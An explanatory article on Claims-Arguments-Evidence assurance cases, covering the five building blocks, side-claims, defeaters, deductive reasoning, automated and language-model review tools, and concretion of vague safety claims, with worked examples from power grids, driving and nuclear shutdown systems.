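# The five building blocks of Claims-Arguments-Evidence assurance cases

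## What a CAE argument is and where the five blocks came from

An assurance case is a documented argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as safety, security or reliability. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The system can be anything from a medical device to a power grid. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe the aim as justifiable confidence that a claim about such a property is true.

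Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a method and notation for writing these cases. Adelard, a London consultancy now part of NCC Group, developed it in the 1990s. Around the same time, researchers at the University of York developed the main alternative, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In 2014 Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova, who worked at both Adelard and City University London, proposed that every step of a CAE argument should be one of five types, which they called building blocks.

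The organisation that develops or operates the system normally writes the case, and a regulator, certifier or other independent reviewer judges it. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, say that most regulations and guidelines for critical systems require a documented case of this kind. Varadarajan, Rushby and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)*, say that a case both communicates the grounds for trusting a system to other people and records the developers' own reasoning. The second role matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) point out in *Assurance 2.0*, outside reviewers usually appear only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Until then, the people examining the case are largely those who want it to succeed.

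### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples as broad as "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" and as narrow as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a description of an observation or experiment, or a pointer to one. Unlike a claim, a file of test results is neither true nor false, and somebody has to judge what it shows. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence, or lesser claims, to the claim in question.

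Bloomfield and Rushby use a small example about software testing. Suppose engineers have run a large number of random tests and want to use the results to show that a system is reliable. The results are worth nothing unless the testing was done properly, so somewhere in the case there has to be a claim that the test process is sound. Picture that claim as an oval at the top of a page. Below it is a box for the argument, and below the box are three more ovals:

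- the test oracle (the means of deciding whether each test outcome was correct) is sound;
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software under test is the actual software.

These three are subclaims, and the claim at the top is their parent claim. The engineers draw another argument box under the first subclaim, and under that box a rectangle for evidence, such as the record of an exercise that validated the oracle. "The oracle is sound" is therefore both a subclaim of the top claim and the parent claim for the evidence below it. A full case repeats this pattern many times.

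*Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) describes software that applies a set of rules for CAE diagrams, called the CAE normal form. A claim may connect only to an argument, so an author cannot join one claim directly to another and leave the reason unstated. Every argument supports exactly one claim and needs at least one subclaim or item of evidence beneath it. Evidence has nothing beneath it. Each claim has only one argument beneath it, so an author with two independent reasons for believing a claim must bring them into a single argument, or restructure the claims, and explain how the reasons combine. A claim or an item of evidence may support several arguments, so the diagram is often not strictly a tree, though people usually call it one.

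### The generic block and what it owes to Toulmin

A block consists of one argument and the claims immediately above and below it. Besides the parent claim, the subclaims and the name of the argument, the generic CAE block can include four other elements. The justification explains in prose why the subclaims establish the parent claim, and the side-warrant states the conditions under which they do. Backing is the material that supports the justification, and system information is what a reader needs to know about the system to follow the argument.

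In the testing example, the justification would explain how the oracle, the procedure and the choice of software together make the testing trustworthy. The side-warrant would state that only these three things can undermine a test process. The author has to support this substantial assertion with something like a hazard analysis of the testing itself. A textbook on statistical testing could serve as backing, and the version number of the tested software could serve as system information.

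Most of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a model of argument meant to fit how people reason in practice better than formal logic did. In his model, a claim rests on facts, called its grounds. The warrant explains why those facts support the claim, and backing supports the warrant if a listener doubts it. Bishop and colleagues built Adelard's safety case method, ASCAD, on these four notions. Subclaims and evidence take the place of grounds, and the justification inside the argument box serves as the warrant.

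The side-warrant was introduced with the building blocks. Netkachova and colleagues list it as an enhancement to classical CAE, meant to make an author address whether, and in what circumstances, the parent claim can be deduced from the subclaims. Unlike a Toulmin warrant, which may be only a rule of thumb, a side-warrant is itself a claim that someone can check and find false.

### From free-form steps to five types

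The idea that a safety case needs an explicit argument is fairly recent. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to the "structured safety case" of the 1970s, in which developers had to explain how the design and the checks on it combined to ensure safety. In the 1990s practitioners began to organise the argument itself around claims, and CAE and GSN appeared. Neither notation had rules for what a single step should look like. On some early readings, the lines between a claim and its subclaims showed only how the document was divided into parts, and did not represent inferences.

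As a result, people wrote cases in many styles. Netkachova and colleagues complain that these styles differed in expressive power, which made cases hard to compare and left little hope of giving the diagrams an exact meaning. Adelard had collected some recurring ways to split a claim, for example by the system's architecture, by its functions, by the attributes that make up a property, or over time. This list helps an author who has already decided to split a claim, but much of a case involves other steps, such as sharpening vague wording, moving from the real system to a model of it, working out numbers and attaching test reports.

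Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, put all of these moves into one short list. The various ways of splitting became versions of a single block, decomposition, and four other blocks covered the rest:

- Concretion gives some aspect of a claim a more precise definition, as when "the system is reliable" becomes "the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000".
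- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, such as a model of it.
- Decomposition partitions some aspect of a claim and makes a separate claim about each part.
- Calculation, or proof, derives a value stated in the claim from other values, or proves the claim outright.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim which that evidence directly supports.

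The 2014 abstract attributes the five blocks to "an empirical analysis of the real case structures" but doesn't give the number of cases. The 2015 paper by Netkachova and colleagues adds that the developers of the blocks reviewed "a wide range of cases" from the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors, and that the blocks captured "most of what was being expressed". It does not state how many cases they reviewed, how they chose them, how they classified each step, or which steps the blocks did not capture. The *ASCE 5.1 datasheet*, for Adelard's commercial case-drawing software, repeats the phrase about empirical analysis without adding detail.

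Experienced practitioners probably looked through many cases, a good number of which they likely already knew, and wrote down the kinds of argument step that recurred. This is a reasonable way to design a notation, but it is much weaker support for the idea that five is the right number of blocks. Testing that would require cases written by other people.

### What the authors hoped to gain

Bloomfield and Netkachova expected the blocks to simplify the structure of cases and standardise how authors present them. They thought the blocks might also make claims more precise, and they wanted components that authors could reuse in both ordinary and more formal cases.

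The blocks were also meant to help authors decide how to continue an unfinished diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that with only five blocks to pick from, developers are less "bewildered by choice". Netkachova and colleagues made a memory aid for this purpose, the "helping hand", a drawing of a hand annotated with hints and questions. An author can ask which of the five blocks would be best at that point, which is easier than asking what to do next because there are only five possible answers.

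Their software is a plug-in for Adelard's ASCE tool. Once the author picks a block, the plug-in reads the name of the object from the top claim and drafts the text of the subclaims, the argument and the side-warrant, which the author can then edit. By 2015 the team had used the blocks in drafting guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear instrumentation and control systems, in templates for arguing from statistical tests, and in a master's course at City. They reported that this experience showed the blocks to be useful, but they had designed the blocks themselves and did not compare cases built with them against cases built without them.

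### The usual order of the blocks

The five blocks tend to appear in a regular order. Claims at the top of a case are broad, so the author starts with concretion. Substitution then moves the argument from the system in the world to things engineers can analyse, often through several models in turn, for instance from the system in service to its specification and then to the code. Evidence incorporation comes at the bottom. Decomposition and calculation appear wherever the argument branches.

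A case for a power grid illustrates most of this. Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015), in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, studied whether Nordic32, a reference transmission network with 32 substations, would stay reliable under cyber-attack. Their top claim was that the network satisfies its critical reliability properties. Nobody could demonstrate that against every conceivable attack, so they used a concretion block to narrow the claim to "specific design basis attacks", a documented set of attacks that the system has to withstand. In the study, they analysed one type, an attack through a substation's firewall.

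Next, because such an experiment cannot be run on a live grid, a substitution block replaced the claim about the real network under real attacks with a claim about a model of the network under simulated attacks. A decomposition block then split "critical reliability properties" in two. The lost power must not exceed 20% of the system's nominal capacity, and each consumer must have supply at least 99% of the time. The second figure applies to each consumer because an average could hide a consumer who was cut off permanently. Finally, evidence incorporation blocks tied each of these claims to the results of simulation runs, each covering the equivalent of ten years of operation. The diagrams contain no calculation block, since the simulation tool did the arithmetic and the results entered the case as evidence.

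The substitution step is also a rare concrete example of a block proving useful. Its side-warrant was that the model in its simulated environment was equivalent to the real network in operation. To support that, Netkachova and colleagues had to argue separately that the models of the system, its use and its environment were realistic. The argument failed for the model of use, which had every load drawing constant power, whereas real consumption rises and falls. They kept the simplification, arguing that the power utilities manage the fluctuations and lie outside the model, but they recorded it. A careful modeller might have spotted the problem anyway, but in a free-form case the step from grid to model could easily have passed without comment.

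### Assurance 2.0

The blocks of 2014 and 2015 left authors a lot of freedom. For instance, the ASCE plug-in let an author word a side-warrant informally or have the tool generate a mathematical version. In 2020 Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, published a manifesto for a stricter form of CAE that they named Assurance 2.0. They were worried about new kinds of system, including autonomous ones whose main functions depend on machine learning, and about assurance's reputation for being expensive and slowing development. They proposed to address both by making assurance more rigorous, which they admit is counterintuitive.

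The five blocks stayed the same, but the standard for using them changed. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reprint the helping hand and still allow "just 5 kinds" of block. In the older practice, a step could be inductive, with subclaims that strongly support the parent claim without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive where possible, so that the parent must be true if everything beneath it is, and they want authors to flag the exceptions and take special care with them. They also ask whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite, because weak evidence may fit both. Authors must search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case, and record what they did about each one. General knowledge about a method, such as what makes a test campaign sound, goes into a separate reviewed document called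 a theory, so that authors don't have to improvise it while writing a case.

Some of this has been built into software tools. Varadarajan and colleagues developed CLARISSA, which supports cases in the Assurance 2.0 style, under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Assurance 2.0 calls the side-warrant a side-claim. The name fits because Bloomfield and Rushby treat it logically as one more subclaim. Together with the other subclaims, it establishes the parent claim, and it needs support of its own.

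## Side-claims: what makes a step sound

Concretion, substitution, decomposition and calculation each infer a claim from one or more other claims. Bloomfield and Rushby call these four blocks reasoning steps, to distinguish them from evidence incorporation, which starts from an observation. All reasoning steps have the same logical form, and whether a step is sound depends mostly on its side-claim.

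### The logical form of a step

Let C stand for the parent claim, S for all the subclaims taken together, and W for the side-claim. The arrow in "X → Y" means "if X is true, then Y is true". Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write a reasoning step as:

W → (S → C)

In words, if the side-claim holds, the subclaims together are enough to establish the parent claim. In the software testing example, S is the three subclaims about the oracle, the procedure and the software under test, and W is the statement that nothing else can undermine a test process.

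The formula is equivalent to a simpler one:

(W and S) → C

W → (S → C) and (W and S) → C are equivalent because they are false in exactly the same situation. An implication is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So W → (S → C) is false only when W is true and S → C is false, which happens only when W and S are both true and C is false. That is also the only situation in which (W and S) → C is false. Logically, the side-claim is another premise.

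Bloomfield and Rushby keep the side-claim separate anyway, because they want the question of whether the subclaims fully justify the parent claim to be considered separately, and because this keeps the main argument short. The two kinds of claim also need different work. An engineer can establish that the oracle is sound by examining it, but to establish that only three things can undermine a test process, the engineer has to think about testing in general and look hard for a fourth. The author can give the side-claim its own argument, develop it as a separate subcase, or declare it as an assumption. Sometimes the other claims don't make sense without the side-claim. As Bloomfield and Rushby note in their manifesto, a claim about the ratio x/y needs a side-claim that y is not zero.

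Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object to treating the side-claim as just another premise. They allow a claim to be true, false or uncertain. Under their rule, if the side-claim is true, the parent claim takes whatever value the subclaims have. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent is uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby also use three values, but they treat all the premises alike, so the parent is true if every premise is true and "unsupported" otherwise.

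These rules disagree only when the side-claim is true and a subclaim is false. Hafver and colleagues then call the parent false, while Bloomfield and Rushby call it unsupported, because refuting a reason for a claim doesn't refute the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to be right about steps in general. For example, a pessimistic model of a power grid might fail a test that the real grid would pass. Hafver and colleagues' rule suits steps in which the parent can't be true unless the subclaims are, and they have not yet tried it on real cases.

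### Valid arguments and sound ones

Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, wrote a teaching example that Bloomfield and Rushby reuse. A teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four subclaims:

- Tim has satisfied all the legal requirements for driving;
- he has not been in an accident;
- he has a reputation for driving safely;
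- nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

This argument is logically valid if its steps fit together so that anyone who accepts every step must accept the conclusion. In CAE, checking validity means checking the shape of the diagram. The diagram must be connected and have a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or a declared assumption. Defeaters complicate the check a little. The check requires no knowledge of driving. Drawing tools largely guarantee that a diagram passes, because they use a single oval for a claim that one step establishes and another uses.

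Soundness is harder, because the steps and evidence must also be justified well enough for a reader to accept them as true. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) shows how Tim's case could fail here. Suppose the case cites testimonials praising Tim's driving, and one of them mentions a minor collision that never reached the official records. The records then support only the claim that Tim has no recorded accident, but the top claim depends on his having had no accident at all. The diagram hasn't changed and the argument is still valid, but it is unsound. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general pattern, in which a step needs claim C but the justification beneath it establishes a different claim, C′, while the oval is still labelled C.

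### Reading an argument as a proof

Bloomfield and Rushby want people to read a finished case as a proof, though not a mathematical one. Its premises are English sentences that a competent reader finds reasonable or plausible. Reading a prose argument this way is called Natural Language Deductivism (NLD). The premises include both the evidence steps and the reasoning steps, so the reader has to accept that W and S imply C in each reasoning step. If the reader accepts all the premises, the top claim follows by elementary logic. But it can't be more certain than the premises, so it too is only plausible.

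The logic is elementary because it treats each claim, such as "The oracle is sound", as a single unit that is either true or false. Engineers use a suitable tool outside the argument for complicated reasoning, such as proving that source code satisfies its specification, and cite the result as evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification to be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge, because plausibility would be a low standard for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The people responsible must have looked for doubts so thoroughly, and answered them so well, that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, such as what happens if a system that tolerates two faults has more than two. The case can record that risk as accepted, provided somebody has considered how likely and how serious it is.

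### The missing premise

Tim could meet all four conditions and still be dangerous, for instance because he has never driven at night. The step from the four subclaims to "Tim is a safe driver" is therefore inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every inductive step hides an "anonymous doubt", since without a doubt it would be deductive. Either the step is simply wrong or it lacks a premise. Call the missing premise M. Adding it makes the step deductive:

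(S and M) → C

M now serves as a side-claim, and a suitable M always exists. By the equivalence shown earlier, (S and M) → C is the same as M → (S → C), so any M that fills the gap must imply S → C, and S → C itself fills the gap. Deductive steps are therefore very easy to produce. An author can always add the side-claim "if Tim meets these four conditions, he is a safe driver", which only repeats the step that somebody doubted.

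A useful M gives a reviewer something to investigate, such as "no other factor makes a young man an unsafe driver". Jon's friends can't establish that. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate theory of driving safety in young men, containing the historical data and risk factors. The case would cite this theory, and the case's side-claims would cover whether the theory is credible and whether it applies to Tim.

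An author who suspects a gap but hasn't yet worked out what M is can still mark the place. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways of doing this, any one of which is enough:

- put a warning symbol on the argument box to show that the step is inductive;
- add a subclaim that reads "possibly missing" and leave it without support;
- attach a defeater to the argument box, to a particular subclaim, or to both.

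These choices have different effects in the CLARISSA software. The warning symbol is only a note to the reader and doesn't affect the software's assessment. An empty "possibly missing" subclaim or an uninvestigated defeater makes the parent claim unsupported, and the software carries this status up to the top claim. If the author instead records M as an assumption and justifies it, the software counts it as true and the case can close. Because the same sentence can block a case or allow it to close depending on how the author labels it, reviewers should look at the assumptions first.

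Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps while a system is still in development, and even a finished case may keep one that is recorded as a residual doubt.

### Objections to deductivism

Bloomfield and Rushby report that the philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" as an insult, to stress that this style of argument doesn't adequately represent informal argument, such as debate. Tim's case shows why someone might think so. A friend who tells Jon's father that Tim has never had an accident is offering a good reason to trust Tim. The friend doesn't mean that everybody who has never had an accident is a safe driver. If a reader supplies that sentence as M to make the argument deductive, they give a reasonable argument a false premise.

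Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are setting a standard for assurance cases, where a gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw, rather than describing informal argument in general. They adopt the label "with pride". This seems a fair answer to Govier, since an engineer who signs off a flight control system should be more explicit than a friend vouching for a driver. But it doesn't settle how well the standard fits the cases people write. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes assurance arguments as typically inductive, so applying deductivism to an existing case means rewriting many of its steps, and each rewritten step can end up with an M that is too strong to be true.

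There are also doubts about how far these arguments should be formalised. Patrick Graydon and Holloway studied methods for calculating numerical confidence in a case and found that all of them could give implausible results, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Their finding is about numbers rather than deductive steps, but it is a reason to be wary of exact methods that rest on informal judgements. Murugesan and colleagues, who want more automation, concede that fully formal notations are hard to learn and can't express everything an author needs to state. NLD avoids most of these problems because the claims stay in English. But the "proof" then depends on people reading the English in the same way, and Bloomfield and Rushby have observed that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently.

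### Does the doubt go away?

Making a step deductive could just move the doubt into its side-claim, although the manifesto says that deductive steps leave doubts with nowhere to hide. Suppose a step splits "the system is safe" into one subclaim per hazard. To make it deductive, the author adds a side-claim that the team has identified all the hazards and that the subclaims cover them singly and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting this with evidence that the team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. However, a diligent team can still miss a hazard. The subclaims and side-claim together now entail that the system is safe, but the evidence doesn't entail the side-claim, so the doubt about whether the team thought of everything is as large as before.

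This happens whenever an author makes an inductive step deductive by adding a premise, M. Since M has to imply S → C, it is at most as certain as the inference it replaces, and less certain if the author words it too strongly. Deductivism therefore moves the uncertainty into M without removing it.

Moving the doubt into a side-claim is still worthwhile. In an example from Hafver and colleagues, software uses machine learning to find cracks in images of structures, and the top claim is that it detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The evidence is a test in which the software did as well as experts looking at the same images, and the knowledge behind this result is strong. The side-claim is that experts perform as well with images as they do in a physical inspection. They might well find more cracks when standing next to the structure, so the side-claim is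 uncertain, which makes the top claim uncertain too under the DNV rule. A reader who saw only the test result might have accepted the software. With the side-claim written out, the team knows that more image tests won't help and that it should compare experts using images with experts on site.

The example also shows how to repair a step that lacks a premise. In a decomposition, the author can add another subclaim. Substitution and concretion normally have only one subclaim, so Bloomfield and Rushby say the new one can go either below the existing argument or above it. If the author puts it above, the existing argument keeps its shape but supports a weaker claim, in this case that the software matches experts who look at images. To reach the original top claim, a new step combines this with a claim that those experts match experts on site. This way, nobody has to redo the work underneath.

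### Defeaters aimed at steps

A doubt can start as a feeling that something is wrong. In Assurance 2.0, it becomes a defeater, with its own subcase, once someone has stated it as a specific claim and begun to investigate it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) compare a defeater, which is a way an argument might go wrong, to a hazard in a system. Engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but often without writing down their doubts, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

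The literature sorts defeaters by what they attack. In the scheme from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), a rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false, for example that Tim crashed a car last month. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, perhaps because all the testimonials come from Tim's family. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, for example by pointing out that all four subclaims are true but leave out driving at night. Usage varies, and the manifesto also applies "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak for its claim. An undercutting defeater is the natural way to challenge a side-claim, since denying W is a way of denying that S is enough for C.

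In a small example from *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues split the claim "the light is OK" into three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. A side-claim states that this list is complete. A defeater attached to the side-claim reads "missing cases", and its subcase proposes three: the bulb works now but will soon wear out, the switch will soon wear out, or the wiring will soon fail. Any one of these would sustain the defeater, so the case's author has to refute all three. For the bulb, the author replies that it is an LED labelled as lasting 10,000 hours.

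Refuting all three proposals shows that these additions don't matter, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. The electricity supply, for example, appears in neither list. A defeater tests a side-claim only against objections that somebody thought of, so the test depends on how thoroughly people looked for them.

When the investigation confirms a defeater, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too, or explicitly accept the flaw as a minor residual risk. When it refutes the defeater, they can keep the record for later reviewers who may have the same worry. Until the defeater is resolved, the challenged claim is unsupported, and so is every claim above it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to arguments about advanced AI systems and looks at the best order for investigating defeaters, since a single open one can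 prevent the top claim from being established.

The CLARISSA software presumes that a step is sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick a box for each step they approve, but preferred defeaters because a defeater records why someone objected. This is a good reason, but it means that a step three experts have examined and accepted without comment looks the same as a step nobody has read. In eliminative argumentation, a related method that builds confidence by removing doubts, an author can mark an inference rule "Is OK" to show that nothing can undercut it. Assurance 2.0 could add a similar positive mark with little effort.

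### Where to look for faults

Having five block types should make defeaters easier to find, because blocks of the same type should have similar faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think it feasible to list candidate defeaters for each block and apply the lists systematically, perhaps automatically. Such a list could start with denials of the block's usual side-claim. For a decomposition over hazards, these would include "the list omits a hazard" and "the argument ignores combinations of hazards". But Bloomfield and Rushby left the methods of discovery to a later report, and Bloomfield and colleagues also put systematic search outside the scope of their 2024 report. The idea is more a proposal than a set of lists that an engineer could use.

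CLARISSA also attaches typical defeaters to theories. When an author applies a theory, the software draws the standard argument and adds the potential defeaters that the author has to answer. Standards can also supply defeaters. In one drone case, any objective of a relevant standard that the main argument had not met could go into the diagram as a defeater until somebody met it.

These methods have had some use. Varadarajan and colleagues recorded defeaters throughout their assurance case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. Most concerned inadequate justifications or claims that needed more evidence. They don't report how many they found or how many an independent reviewer would have added.

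### Checking a case with a logic engine

Murugesan and colleagues also used the ArduCopter case to test whether a computer could find faults in an argument's meaning as well as its structure. They used answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can handle exceptions and incomplete information. Their engine, s(CASP), starts from a question, works backwards to the statements that would answer it, and shows the steps behind the result.

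The author first breaks each claim into an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. A plug-in then translates the diagram into a program. Evidence becomes facts, each argument becomes a rule that derives the parent claim from the side-claim and subclaims, and defeaters become constraints that count against claims. The engine can then run six kinds of check.

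| Check | What the engine looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Whether the top claim follows and no defeater is still open | "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose" |
| Use of theories | Whether each application of a theory matches the theory's definition | A theory of static code analysis |
| Consistency | Incompatible properties of the same object | "No vulnerabilities" beside "residual security risks" |
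| Adequacy | Whether all the properties that a claim needs are present | Test conformance needs test cases for the requirements, passing results and structural coverage |
| Completeness | Whether every object of one type has a certain property | Every assessment is finished |
| Compatible theories | Theories that conflict when used together | Theories for different levels of software criticality |

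The completeness check, which required every assessment of the system to be complete, produced the clearest finding. The engine found that the case did not record the security assessment as complete. As an illustration, Murugesan and colleagues also show the output for a case that lacks the claim that the software is innocuous (has no unacceptable side effects).

People wrote the rules for consistency and adequacy by hand, so the engine can find only the kinds of fault that somebody anticipated. It also checks only what the author entered. In Tim's case, it could detect the conflict between the testimonial and the claim of no accidents if someone had entered the collision as a property of Tim and written a rule against the combination. If the author had entered the testimonial as "good reputation", the engine would detect no conflict.

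More importantly, the engine doesn't check whether W and S imply C, because the translation has already made that implication a rule. In the ArduCopter case, one rule derives "fit for purpose" from the claim that the software has three "overarching properties" (it does what people intended, correctly and without unacceptable side effects). The side-claim's formal label is "explored as means of compliance". Read literally, this doesn't justify the step, since exploring a means of compliance doesn't show that it is enough. The engine can't detect this problem, though an alert reviewer might.

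Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but give no figures for how many faults the checks caught or missed and no comparison with human reviewers. So the checks look useful for repetitive work on a large case that changes often, but there is no evidence yet that they find the most important faults.

### Later tools

The situation was similar a year later. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) found that existing tools mostly review structure and that most work on logical soundness focuses on fallacies. It also found that newer methods based on large language models cover a limited range of defeaters and still depend on human judgement. *CoDefeater* had earlier tested such models on two case studies to see whether they could help analysts identify defeaters and think of new ones.

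*LLMs as Judges* (2025) writes review criteria as logical rules, much as Murugesan and colleagues do, but turns the rules into step-by-step prompts for a language model, which looks for problems and suggests repairs. The paper develops the method on GSN cases written by hand. A language model can read the prose justification that s(CASP) skips, so in principle it could object to the weak side-claim in the ArduCopter case. But it can make mistakes that a logic engine can't, and somebody has to check its objections.

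*Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in a case, makes a narrower check before it calculates anything. It tests whether the author's formulas obey 12 rules for handling defeaters. This can expose a formula that treats a defeater wrongly, but it can't find a defeater that nobody thought of.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) standardises how defeaters are recorded and leaves people or software to find them. Each card identifies the claim or evidence being challenged and gives the rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and remaining risk. It also lists who raised or reviewed the defeater and their expertise. The expertise entry helps reviewers judge a side-claim such as "we have identified all the hazards", because they can see whether anyone who knew the subject had looked for missing hazards.

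## Concretion: giving a vague claim a precise meaning

A concretion block has a single subclaim, which restates the parent claim in more precise terms. Authors need it because words such as "safe", "secure" and "correct" are too vague for evidence to settle the claims that use them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives "the system is adequately safe" as an example of a top claim that evidence can't directly support or refute.

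Vague wording also lets people think they agree when they don't. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the assessment "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

A precise subclaim usually has to specify the property the system must have, the system's boundary, the environment it works in, the time span the claim covers, and the threshold to be met. These details can be in the claim itself or in a document it refers to. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that saying tests show a system "performs correctly" requires a description of what "correct" means, which they call a model. A concretion block typically supports a claim about an abstract property and model with a claim about more concrete ones.

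### A constructed example

Here is a constructed example. A nuclear reactor has a shutdown system, which must stop the reactor when its temperature, pressure or some other measurement goes out of range. The operator's top claim is "the shutdown system is safe". A concretion block supports it with this subclaim:

> On demands of the listed kinds, in the stated plant, the shutdown system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000.

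A demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails to shut it down. The figure is realistic because early nuclear protection systems typically went through extensive random testing to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000.

| Phrase | What it settles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "On demands of the listed kinds" | The events the system must respond to, such as a loss of coolant | Any event missing from the list, such as a deliberate attack |
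| "in the stated plant" | The equipment and operating conditions around the system | The same system in another plant, or in this one after a modification |
| "pfd" | The property: the reactor shuts down when it has to | Unnecessary shutdowns, and how bad each failure would be |
| "at most 1 in 1,000" | The threshold | How often demands occur, and whether the failures are all of one kind |

The subclaim doesn't specify the time span or the system's boundary. A figure that is right for new equipment may be wrong after ten years of wear. "The shutdown system" could mean only the electronics that make the decision, or it could include the sensors and the control rods. A careful author would add something like "from the sensors to the control rods, until the overhaul in year ten".

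The frequency of demands matters because the expected number of failed shutdowns per year is the number of demands per year multiplied by the pfd. If the pfd is exactly 1 in 1,000, a plant with one demand a year will have, on average, one failed shutdown every 1,000 years, and a plant with 20 demands a year will have one every 50 years. The subclaim is true of both plants, but few people would call the second one safe.

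The figure of 1 in 1,000 is part of the claim and is separate from anyone's confidence that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby draw the same distinction between being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults and claiming that its reliability is better than 99.9%. An engineer could be very sure of a modest pfd or doubtful about an impressive one. Calculation would determine how many tests the engineer needs to support the figure.

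### What "safe", "secure" and "correct" become in practice

UK regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, considers concretion particularly relevant under such rules. His example replaces the unqualified claim that a system is safe with a claim about the probability of various kinds of loss event or failure.

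However, meeting a probability threshold isn't enough to establish ALARP. Suppose the shutdown system meets its threshold of 1 in 1,000, but a cheap extra sensor would halve the pfd. The subclaim is true, but the risk is still higher than it reasonably needs to be. The precise claim needs a second half, such as "and no further reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk". This is more definite than "safe" because a reviewer can go through a list of possible measures and their costs. Somebody still has to judge what is reasonable.

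The fundamental requirement for commercial aircraft is that a catastrophic failure condition is "not anticipated to occur" in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. The regulators' guidance also gives a figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which it describes as "an aid to engineering judgment". Whether the figure matches the requirement depends on the size of the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the lifetime of a type might cover 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. Suppose that each flight lasts an hour and that one failure condition occurs at exactly the permitted rate. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 10% over 10⁸ flights. Over 10⁹ flights it is about 63%, and few people would describe an event that likely as "not anticipated to occur".

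Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to start from the verbal criterion. They suggest that it might mean a probability of at least 0.9 that the type gets through its whole life without such a failure, but they point out a gap in this concretion. If assurance provides only 90% confidence that each type is free of critical faults, we can expect about one type in ten to have them. So they also want evidence, for example from test flights, that an aircraft with faults would be unlikely to fail critically.

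Assurance cases usually make "secure" precise by naming the threats. Rushby's example replaces "the system is secure" with "the system is secure against specific threats", and the power grid case did this by narrowing its top claim to design basis attacks. A list of threats can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby mention that advances outside the system can make a cryptographic key too short. A security claim therefore needs a time span at least as much as a safety claim does.

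"Correct" commonly becomes "satisfies its high-level requirements", which are the software requirements that developers derive from the requirements for the whole system. Engineers can largely justify replacing the first claim with the second. Rushby reads one section of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, as an argument that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Reviewers must check that the high-level requirements correctly include everything in the system requirements and contain nothing extraneous. If both hold, software that satisfies its high-level requirements also meets the system requirements that apply to it.

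### The side-claim and who can support it

The side-claim of a concretion block is that whatever satisfies the precise claim also satisfies the vague one, as understood by the people entitled to define its terms. For the reactor, it might be "For this plant, the regulator counts a shutdown system that meets the stated condition as safe."

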